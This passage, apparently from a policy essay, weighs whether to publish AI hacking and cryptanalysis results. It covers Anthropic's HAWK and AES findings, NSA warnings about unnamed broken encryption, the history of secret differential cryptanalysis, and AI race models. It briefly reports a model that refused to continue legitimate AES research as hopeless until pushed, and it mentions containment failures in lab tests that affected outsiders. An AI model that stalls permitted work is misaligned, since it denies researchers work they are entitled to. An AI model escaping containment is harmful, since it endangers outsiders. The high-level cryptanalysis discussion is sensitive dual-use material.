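Private warnings could soften the effect on defenders. Project Glasswing's members could have started finding and fixing flaws in April even without a public announcement, much as a maintainer does under coordinated disclosure. This approach works for a few dozen companies, perhaps a few hundred, but not for the local utilities and small businesses that most need to install patches faster, because a secret shared with all of them would soon reach foreign intelligence services.

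Publishers could get most of the benefit of delay by holding back only part of a document. They could warn everyone immediately that a model can now build working exploits cheaply, and withhold the exact scores, costs and token budgets until a similar model is freely available. Researchers and anyone trying to check the company's claims would have to wait, and meanwhile they would have good reason to suspect that the warning was marketing. A statement from an outside tester who had seen the figures would reduce that suspicion.

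In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on Chinese AI models but kept one annex classified. The public part contains their findings, their recommendations and an annex on links between Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force. The committees had received classified briefings during their seven-month investigation, so they could publish conclusions without releasing all the evidence behind them.

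The chairmen wrote that Zhipu's newest model had matched Mythos Preview at building exploits five months after the American model appeared. They counted to September, when Anthropic reported the comparison, rather than to Zhipu's release of the model in August. They concluded that officials could no longer assume a safe six-month lead in critical areas such as cybersecurity. If so, a six-month delay in publishing American scores would usually be too long.

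The committees revealed far more than the White House, which withheld all 60 pages of its records on the review framework. The contents page at least shows that a classified annex exists, but the public can't tell whether the annex strengthens the published findings, qualifies them or deals with something else. If the committees stated, as METR did, whether the conclusions depend on the hidden part, they would answer much of that question without giving foreign readers the evidence.

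## The cryptography findings of 2026 and the older dispute over secrecy

In 2026 AI models also began to find weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption, not only in the software that uses it. Such a finding is a method of attack, so it is more useful to a rival state than a test score. Anthropic published two sets of these findings in full, one in July and one in November. In the first week of December, American officials warned of further discoveries without describing them.

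### HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, which lets a recipient check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. An international team that included Leiden University researchers designed it to withstand attacks by quantum computers, according to the university's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). The US standards agency NIST was considering it as a standard, and it had survived two years of expert review.

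*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published by Anthropic on 28 July 2026, reports that Claude Mythos Preview found a serious weakness in the cryptographic scheme HAWK in about 60 hours. HAWK hides its key in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The model found an unexploited symmetry in the lattice, a way to rearrange the points that leaves the grid unchanged. Earlier researchers had proved that such a symmetry would permit an attack, but had not established whether anyone could find one in HAWK's lattice.

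The attack roughly halves HAWK's key strength. For the smallest version, the expected number of steps needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to attack, but the designers would have had to double the key size to restore the original security, which would have made HAWK much less appealing.

The work cost about $100,000. The Anthropic researcher who supervised it was not an expert in lattices and mostly advised on managing the project. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners, and then published the full method with working code. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK on 29 July. Nobody was using HAWK, so publication put no one's data at risk.

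Anthropic also published an attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher for bulk data. The attack covers 7 of the 10 rounds of scrambling in AES-128 and is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, but it is still useless in practice because the attacker would need the encrypted versions of 2^105 chosen messages.

A foreign laboratory could learn more from how Anthropic got this result. The model at first refused to look for a better attack on the grounds that the task was hopeless, and a researcher had to keep prompting it to continue. Anthropic published those prompts, along with the model's reasoning from the session that produced the main idea. Any laboratory with a strong enough model could try the same approach on other ciphers.

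### The lattice papers

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. An internal research version of Claude found the results. Martin (2026) reported in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that three of the papers support the security of lattice-based encryption, while the fourth describes a new attack that needs a quantum computer.

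The attack concerns structured lattices, which underlie ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two NIST standards meant to replace today's encryption before quantum computers can break it. The repeating patterns in these lattices make them more efficient but give an attacker something to exploit. Anthropic found no better attack on the main systems that use unstructured lattices, and no better attack on either kind of lattice using ordinary computers.

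The attack is new in how slowly its number of steps grows with n, the size of each structured block. In earlier attacks, the number of steps rises roughly exponentially with n, so doubling n about doubles the exponent. The new attack takes about n^(c log₂ n) steps, which equals 2^(c(log₂ n)²), where c is a constant. Doubling n from 256 to 512 raises (log₂ n)² from 64 to 81, so the exponent grows by only 27%. At some size, the new attack must therefore take fewer steps than the earlier ones.

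The standards are far smaller than that. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a new panel called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), estimated that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations even against the smallest versions. Both standards also gain strength by adding blocks while keeping n at 256, so their stronger versions don't have the larger n that would favour the new attack.

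The panel has 21 experts, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026), and Anthropic had shown several of them the results on 16 November. They advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, use the highest security level they can, and combine schemes based on different mathematics. They also expected researchers to improve the attack but could not say whether the improvements would ever threaten the standards. On 3 December NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

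CIRG also asked AI companies to report which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had spent on each. Such a list would help defenders, because people have more reason to trust a cipher after serious attempts to break it have failed. A rival would learn which attacks were probably not worth trying, which is much less useful than a working method.

### The discoveries nobody has published

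On 2 December the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had told the government of new findings affecting the security of some encryption already in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The NSA separately told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum encryption.

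The warning came two days after the lattice papers and looked as if it might be about them, but on 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, said it was not. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that he called the discovery new and valid and said it affected other algorithms, which he would not name. The NCSC had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels.

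Whitehouse distinguished the discovery from Anthropic's published papers, but Anthropic had made some of the unpublished discoveries itself. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose. They withheld the methods, the names of the algorithms and the exact dates of discovery.

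### What a rival learns from the warning

On the day of the warning, Valsorda (2026), an outside expert, worked out its likely target in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* by comparing the algorithms that the NSA told operators to look for with those it still accepted. The NSA told operators to look for elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, which included the popular 256-bit curves, P-256 and Curve25519, that protect much of the internet. Elliptic-curve encryption relies on a calculation that is easy to do and hard to reverse, and larger curves are harder to attack. The NSA still accepted RSA, an older method based on the difficulty of factoring large numbers.

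Valsorda concluded that 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. He inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because officials mentioned no advance in building quantum ones. He also inferred that it may be too expensive for most attackers. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin interprets the guidance in much the same way in *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026), and adds that AI has apparently made no progress on factoring.

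They could be wrong. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and told people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. A foreign intelligence service can still start looking before it is certain.

A foreign intelligence service now knows that there is a weakness to find. This helps because AI models may stop working on a problem they assess as hopeless, as Mythos Preview did with AES. The service can tell its own model that a weakness exists, suggest where to look and justify spending more on the search. It can also record more encrypted traffic now, in the hope of reading it later.

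Rivals can also use the warning defensively. China's national standard for public-key encryption, SM2, uses a 256-bit elliptic curve, and Russia's signature standard allows curves of that size. If the weakness applies to such curves in general, the warning gives both countries a reason to replace them, and American and British intelligence could lose access to their communications. *Все обсуждали Anthropic, а спецслужбы молчали о другом* (Antipov, 2026) reported the British confirmation on a Russian security site on 5 December.

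The warning was less useful to ordinary defenders. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that the lack of solid information caused panic and could lead to rushed upgrades that take important systems offline. He notes that NIST's statement named no algorithms and seemed to address only the published lattice research. A hospital's IT staff are less able than a foreign cryptographer to work out the target from a list of approved curves. If 256-bit curves are the target, officials could have told everyone to stop using them without explaining the attack, which would have revealed little that experts had not already inferred.

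### Did the NSA ask companies to stop?

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Trump administration had asked AI companies to pause this work, though it was unclear whether all of them had done so. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the research. The report named no sources.

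Citing two people familiar with the matter, Reuters reported the same day that the NSA was considering sweeping restrictions (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). The ideas included security clearances for sensitive research and limits on what commercial users could do (The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*). *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the NSA could get a first look at findings and that all three companies had paused work.

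On 8 December the NSA said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). But it did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*). Its statement is compatible with such a request, because a pause in one field would hardly slow AI as a whole. The NSA probably did make some request of this kind, since two news organisations reported one and it did not deny it. Who agreed to what, and for how long, is much less certain.

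Industry and independent experts argued that controls on research would harm national security (Geller, 2026, *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*). Anthropic and OpenAI had made a similar point in their joint statement, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Pausing research reduces what a spy could steal from an American company, but it also reduces the chance that the company finds the next weakness first.

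### The older dispute

The NSA has tried to control outside research on encryption before. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, applied for a patent on a cipher device in the 1970s. In April 1978 the government sent him a secrecy order under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which forbade him to publish or discuss the invention, on penalty of up to two years in prison. His university protested, and the government withdrew the order in June after a great deal of bad publicity.

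The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then sought an agreement with academics. A study group set up by the American Council on Education recommended in 1981 that researchers voluntarily send cryptography papers to the NSA before publication. The NSA could ask for changes, but authors could refuse them. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

Voluntary review could not guarantee secrecy. In 1989 Xerox held back a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle after the NSA objected, but the programmer John Gilmore got a copy and posted it online. Letting the government see AI companies' findings first would resemble the 1981 scheme, though mandatory clearances would go much further. The NSA might find three companies easier to supervise than hundreds of academics, but it has no such influence over laboratories in China.

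Its most successful secret of this kind was differential cryptanalysis, in which an attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the difference changes as it passes through the cipher. Resulting differences that appear more often than they would by chance reveal information about the key. IBM's researchers knew the technique by 1974, while designing the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which became the US government's standard cipher in 1977. They strengthened DES against it and, after discussions with the NSA, kept the technique and the reasons for their design secret.

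Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for about 16 years, until Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, two Israeli academics, presented it in 1990. Don Coppersmith of IBM confirmed in 1994 that the designers of the Data Encryption Standard had known about the technique, and explained that disclosing it would have weakened America's advantage over other countries in cryptography. The United States presumably used that advantage to read foreign ciphers, but how much it read is not public.

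The secrecy harmed other designers. Japan's telephone company, NTT, published a cipher called FEAL in 1987 that proved very weak against differential cryptanalysis. The secrecy also reduced trust in DES, because IBM could not explain its design choices and critics suspected that the NSA had planted a hidden weakness.

Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that the NSA has done something similar with elliptic curves. In 2015 the agency dropped P-256 from its list of approved algorithms but brought back RSA. It attributed the change to the threat from quantum computers, but Wang replies that these would threaten RSA as well. The evidence is circumstantial, and Whitehouse called the discovery new. But if the theory is right, the NSA left American users exposed for more than a decade to protect its own access.

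Secrecy worked for DES because of two conditions that are missing in 2026. IBM fixed DES before anyone used it, so users were safe without knowing why. The encryption in the December warning is already in use, and its users will not replace it unless someone tells them to. Few people outside government could have found differential cryptanalysis in the 1970s, whereas two competing companies found weaknesses in deployed encryption within months in 2026. Wang expects a Chinese model to repeat the discovery within a year. That is a guess, since AISI's estimated lag of 4 to 7 months is for hacking, not mathematics, but another 16 years of secrecy seems very unlikely.

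### Scores and methods

Anthropic and academic partners also built CryptanalysisBench, a public test of how well models attack ciphers. A rival could learn from a high score how strong a model is, but could not use the score to decrypt anything. Anyone could use the HAWK paper, by contrast, to run the attack it describes.

| What is published | What a rival can do | What a defender can do |
|---|---|---|
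| A score on CryptanalysisBench | Estimate the model's strength | Prepare in general terms |
| The December warning | Choose where to search | Replace the algorithms it singles out |
| The full HAWK method | Run the attack or adapt it | Check the attack and repair or drop the scheme |

The HAWK team needed the method to confirm the attack and decide how to respond, and it withdrew the scheme a day after publication. Encryption in wide use takes far longer to replace. Anthropic and OpenAI aim to finish moving their own systems to new encryption in the first half of 2027, and the NCSC's deadline for the highest-priority systems is the end of 2030, so the usual 90-day period for coordinated disclosure would be much too short. Replacing encryption also cannot protect messages that a rival has already recorded.

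The companies therefore have a strong case for withholding the method until most users have replaced the affected algorithms. The case for withholding the algorithms' names is weaker, because users need the names to know what to replace. Whitehouse said about 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection. The people responsible for the other 30% may not know whether the warning applies to them.

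## Whether it is dangerous for rivals to know each other's strength

A government that learns how well its rival's AI models can hack might slow down, spend more, or take more risks to catch up. Game theorists who have modelled technology races have found that such knowledge can make them safer or more dangerous. Scholars of international relations have studied the related questions of how states prove that they are keeping an arms agreement and when they reveal secret weapons. Most of this work assumes that governments control what their rivals learn, which was not true of the tests published in 2026.

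### A race in which knowledge adds to the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to be any value from 0 to a maximum, µ. Each team chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works, and if the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster.

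A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues worked out the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice, for three levels of information. With no information, teams do not know even their own capability, because they know their resources but not how hard the problem is. With private information, each team knows only its own capability. With public information, every team knows the capability of all teams.

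Suppose two teams compete, with e = 1 and µ = 2. With no information, a team that cuts its safety level, s, by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/2. Since a win is worth s to the team, it gains εs/2. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier by ε, so it loses ε/2. The gain is never larger than the loss, so both teams choose complete safety and there is no disaster.

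With private information, each team sets its safety level at half its capability. A weak team takes more risk because it seldom wins and so loses little by making a win riskier. With public information, the leader's safety level cannot exceed its lead over the other team. If it did, the other team could drop all precautions and win. The table gives the resulting chance of disaster for three pairs of teams and the average over all possible pairs.

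| Capabilities of the two teams | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 and 0.3 | 5% | 0% |
| 1.6 and 1.2 | 20% | 60% |
| 0.6 and 0.2 | 70% | 60% |
| Average over all pairs | 33% | 42% |

Public information removes the danger when one team is far ahead, but triples it when two strong teams are close. The average danger is higher with public information because the teams only have to be close for a dangerous race to occur, while with private information both have to be weak. If µ doubles to 4, so that ability matters more relative to risk-taking, the average falls to 8% with private information but only to 23% with public information.

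This ranking depends on enmity. With e = 0.5 and µ = 1, the risk is 56% when capabilities are private and 42% when they are public. Complete ignorance is the only condition that is never more dangerous than the others, but developers who test their own models are no longer completely ignorant.

### When luck can decide the winner

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the rule that the highest score always wins. In their model of two states, a higher score only makes winning more likely. If the scores are k₁ and k₂, state 1 wins with probability

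exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)).

The number m measures how decisive a lead is. At m = 0, each state has a 50% chance of winning whatever its score. As m grows, the chance that the state with the higher score wins approaches 100%, as in the 2013 model. A lead of 0.2 gives a state a 55% chance of winning at m = 1, 73% at m = 5 and 88% at m = 10.

Decisiveness changes how two states behave when they can see that they are evenly matched. When decisiveness is high (m = 10), a state that cuts its safety level by 0.1 raises its chance of winning from 50% to 73%, so both states are strongly tempted to cut. At m = 1, the same cut raises it only to 52.5%, so both can be careful at little disadvantage. States that cannot see each other's capability respond less to a fall in decisiveness, because they do not know whether the race is close. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore found that public information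 is more dangerous than private information only in highly decisive races. In their main simulation, with enmity of 0.9, public information becomes the more dangerous of the two when m rises above 6.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with Cold War history. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted of mass-producing long-range missiles. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961, when the United States learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. They argue that credible information might have prevented this race. By contrast, the launch of Sputnik was a public demonstration by a rival that was only slightly ahead, and it started a race to space.

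These examples are too few and fit the model too loosely to test it. Emery-Xu and colleagues use South Africa's secret nuclear programme as their example of a small gap that caused no race because rivals could not see it. But South Africa built only six weapons, so the gap between it and the superpowers was never small.

The missile example helps explain the risk in Senator Warner's remark about Mythos and classified systems. That remark was as hard for foreigners to check as Khrushchev's boast. Independent tests with published conditions, such as AISI's, make a rival less likely to fear a gap that does not exist.

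### How well AI hacking fits the race models

Neither model can show whether a rival would treat a high score as a target and spend more, because capabilities are fixed from the start and the teams choose only how much safety to give up. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that later models should let states choose their budgets.

The race in the models also ends when somebody wins, whereas a lead in hacking doesn't last. Open-weight AI models repeatedly caught up with the best closed ones within months. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat enmity partly as a measure of how much the loser stands to lose, and expect little corner-cutting over a new fighter jet that barely changes the balance of power. A few months' lead in hacking is probably closer to the fighter jet than to the first atomic bomb. A government might still see much higher stakes if it believes that the country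 with the best hacking models will also be first to build AI that gives it a lasting advantage.

The assumption of a shared disaster holds in a milder form, since failures of containment in OpenAI's and AISI's tests have already affected outsiders. Any developer can have such an accident, whether or not it leads. Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered this case and found that it makes a race more dangerous, because each state gets less of the benefit of its own precautions and so takes fewer of them. With maximum enmity and no information, safety can fall by half when the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's.

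It is hard to say how decisive a lead in AI is. AISI's steady growth trend suggests that developers know how to turn effort into ability, which would make m high. The sudden jump in April 2026 suggests that luck or an unexpected insight still matters. Governments' beliefs about m may matter more than its true value, and Emery-Xu and colleagues expect governments to see a race as more decisive when they expect rapid progress. Publishers who stress short doubling times could therefore encourage risk-taking even if they never compare two countries. Emery-Xu and colleagues warned against this kind of hype in 2023, but their example now looks weak. They thought excitement about language models was premature because experts put human-level AI decades away.

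None of the three information conditions describes 2026 exactly. Rivals could see each other's released AI models but not the unreleased ones. The Americans could also see more than the Chinese, because the best Chinese models were open-weight. In all three conditions, every team has the same kind of information, so they do not cover this imbalance.

Individual scores also went out of date within months, but the gap between countries, which matters more in the models, changed less. AISI put the lag at around four months in both July and December, although scores rose sharply in between. An old comparison can therefore still give a rival a fair idea of how close the race is.

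Even if secrecy were safer, no government could have chosen it in 2026, because too many companies, institutes and universities in several countries published results.

In these models, publishing a large lead is fairly safe because the trailing team has little to gain from recklessness, but publishing a near-tie is riskier. By that reasoning, AISI's December report that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed comparably to Claude Mythos 5 was more dangerous than Anthropic's April account of a model well ahead of its rivals. The danger was limited, though, because Mythos 5 was by then several months old and AISI had already found the newer Astra models stronger. There is no public evidence that any developer dropped a precaution because of a published hacking score.

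### Knowing the score and knowing the method

Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, separates openness about what AI can do from openness about how to build it. If a laboratory publishes its algorithms or code, its competitors catch up. If it publishes only its capabilities, the gap between them stays the same, but more people can see it. Bostrom argues that openness about capabilities lets society prepare and supervise developers, but could also intensify a race, citing the 2013 model for this risk.

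The 2026 publications contain both kinds of information. A Chinese laboratory can use a benchmark score only to see where it stands, but prompts like those Anthropic published with its AES attack could help it get better results. A publisher worried about a tighter race should therefore cut advice on methods before scores.

A tighter race matters to Bostrom because it takes away the leader's option to pause. He imagines a developer that needs six more months to make a finished AI safe, but would lose its lead in a close race by taking them. A six-month pause would have used up most or all of the lead that AISI measured over open-weight models in 2026, while the 30-day government review in the American framework would have used up only part of it. Published comparisons can help a leader see how long it can pause without losing its lead, but they can also show that it has no time to pause.

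Bostrom also considers governments, outside researchers and the public, whom the race models leave out. They too learn from openness about capabilities, and can put more work into safety when they see that risks are near. AISI's warning to defenders is an example. The 2013 model has nobody in it who could use the information to reduce the harm, so it includes only the disadvantages of publishing. Bostrom says some publishers might want to disclose capabilities only to chosen audiences, as Anthropic did with its Glasswing partners, but he does not say which audiences would be best.

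### Inspections that reveal too much

Rivals could also use information about each other's strength to agree on limits. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the lagging country gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of leading are high, the pact is possible only for some sizes of gap between the two countries, so both governments would need to know roughly how far apart they are. Each would also need to check that the other was keeping its promise.

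Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this checking is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to be thorough enough to catch cheating, but it also reveals other secrets that could help the inspecting state in a war or an arms race. Suppose cheating stops being worthwhile only when inspectors have at least an 80% chance of detecting it, but any access that gives them more than a 60% chance also teaches them how to attack successfully. No level of access then satisfies both sides. In their model, if monitoring revealed nothing else, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

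In their historical cases, the information a monitor needs is often found alongside information a state must protect. In Iraq, the office that hid the country's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, so inspectors who examined it could have helped his enemies overthrow him. Between the world wars, Britain rejected inspections of its land and air forces partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material were. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could easily count. In the 1980s, American negotiators avoided this problem for one class of nuclear missile by designing a sensor for a factory exit that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

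The hacking scores published in 2026 would be poor proof that a state was complying with a treaty, and nobody published them for that purpose. A test shows that a model can do at least a certain amount, but an agreement to limit hacking ability would require evidence that a state has no stronger model. Companies already use new models for weeks before announcing them, and a government could hide one for much longer.

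To rule out a hidden model, inspectors would need access to a developer's computers, and they might leave with the training methods and trained models their own country needed to catch up. A forbidden model would also be harder to recognise than a battleship, because a model that hacks well is usually also a good programming tool. Coe and Vaynman expected cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships for this reason. Their pessimism about arms control therefore seems well founded for AI hacking.

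Their argument gives less reason to worry about ordinary scores, because a percentage on a public benchmark reveals little else that is secret. The risk comes from tests on the publisher's own systems, which can reveal weaknesses of the same kind as Britain's half-empty stores. OpenAI's account of which types of internal software Astra broke is a small example, and the results of testing Mythos on classified networks would be a serious one.

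Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could inspect a state and report only whether it was complying. METR plays a similar role for Anthropic. But both sides have to trust the inspector, and Beijing would be unlikely to accept a California non-profit or a British government institute in that role.

### Revealing a secret weapon

Some weapons, unlike tanks, lose their value once the enemy learns about them. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) calls these clandestine capabilities. In the 1960s the United States kept secret that it could track Soviet missile submarines. When spies told the Soviet Union, it took countermeasures, and the United States needed years to recover part of the ability. But a weapon that nobody knows about cannot deter anyone, so a state has to choose between revealing it for political effect and saving it for war.

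Green and Long recommend that a state ask whether its capability is unique and whether the rival could counter it. Hiding makes most sense when the state could not replace the capability and the rival could easily defeat it. In their later article, *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), they concluded that states are more likely to reveal a capability when it can be duplicated and the rival's ability to respond is in doubt. In 1983, for example, the United States released intercepted Soviet radio traffic to expose Soviet lies about shooting down a Korean airliner. It had other ways to listen, and the Soviet air defence forces were unlikely to change their procedures quickly.

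The same tests give different answers for different parts of the 2026 publications:

| What a publisher could reveal | Is it unique? | Could a rival counter it? | Result of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model's general hacking ability | Only for a few months | Slowly, by securing many networks | Reveal |
| A working exploit for an unknown flaw | Perhaps, until someone else finds the flaw | Quickly, with a patch | Conceal |
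| A practical attack on widely used encryption | Perhaps, but others are searching | Yes, though replacement takes years | Unclear |

States can also show what a weapon does without revealing how it works. According to Green and Long, the United States let the Soviet Union learn that stealth aircraft worked while feeding it false technical information. Holmes, a naval strategist, similarly argued in his review of their article (*Article Review 145*, 2020) that a navy could show that it can hit ships at long range without disclosing the technical details of its missile. OpenAI followed roughly this approach in its account of Astra's browser attack.

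A government would find it much harder to deceive rivals about AI models. AISI, a private tester or the developer might publish a contradictory result if the government exaggerated or understated an American model's hacking ability. Misleading scores would also deceive the country's own hospitals and banks, which need to know how urgently to improve their security.

Green and Long also assume that a state revealing a weapon wants something in return, such as deterrence. OpenAI and Anthropic were not writing for rival states. Their scores may still have impressed foreign governments, but a company's test result carries no threat to use the model, and the US government did not choose the timing or the message. The theory is therefore more useful for deciding what a government should classify than for explaining why companies published their results.

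Secrecy can also keep a capability from the government's own people. Green and Long describe classified war games in which officials without clearance for the details of secret weapons have to take them on trust, and are then poorly prepared to use them. The classified AI benchmark could create the same problem for CAISI's staff, members of Congress and officials who protect civilian networks, if they are not among the few who see the results.

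The theory fits defence least well. The Soviet countermeasure of quieter submarines was purely a loss to the US Navy. But Americans and their rivals run much of the same software, so when Anthropic reports a flaw in Linux, the patch closes a way into Chinese servers and also protects American ones. Under Green and Long's tests, such a flaw would be better hidden, and an intelligence agency that wanted to use it might agree. But the United States has so many exposed networks that it often benefits from the same countermeasure as its rival.
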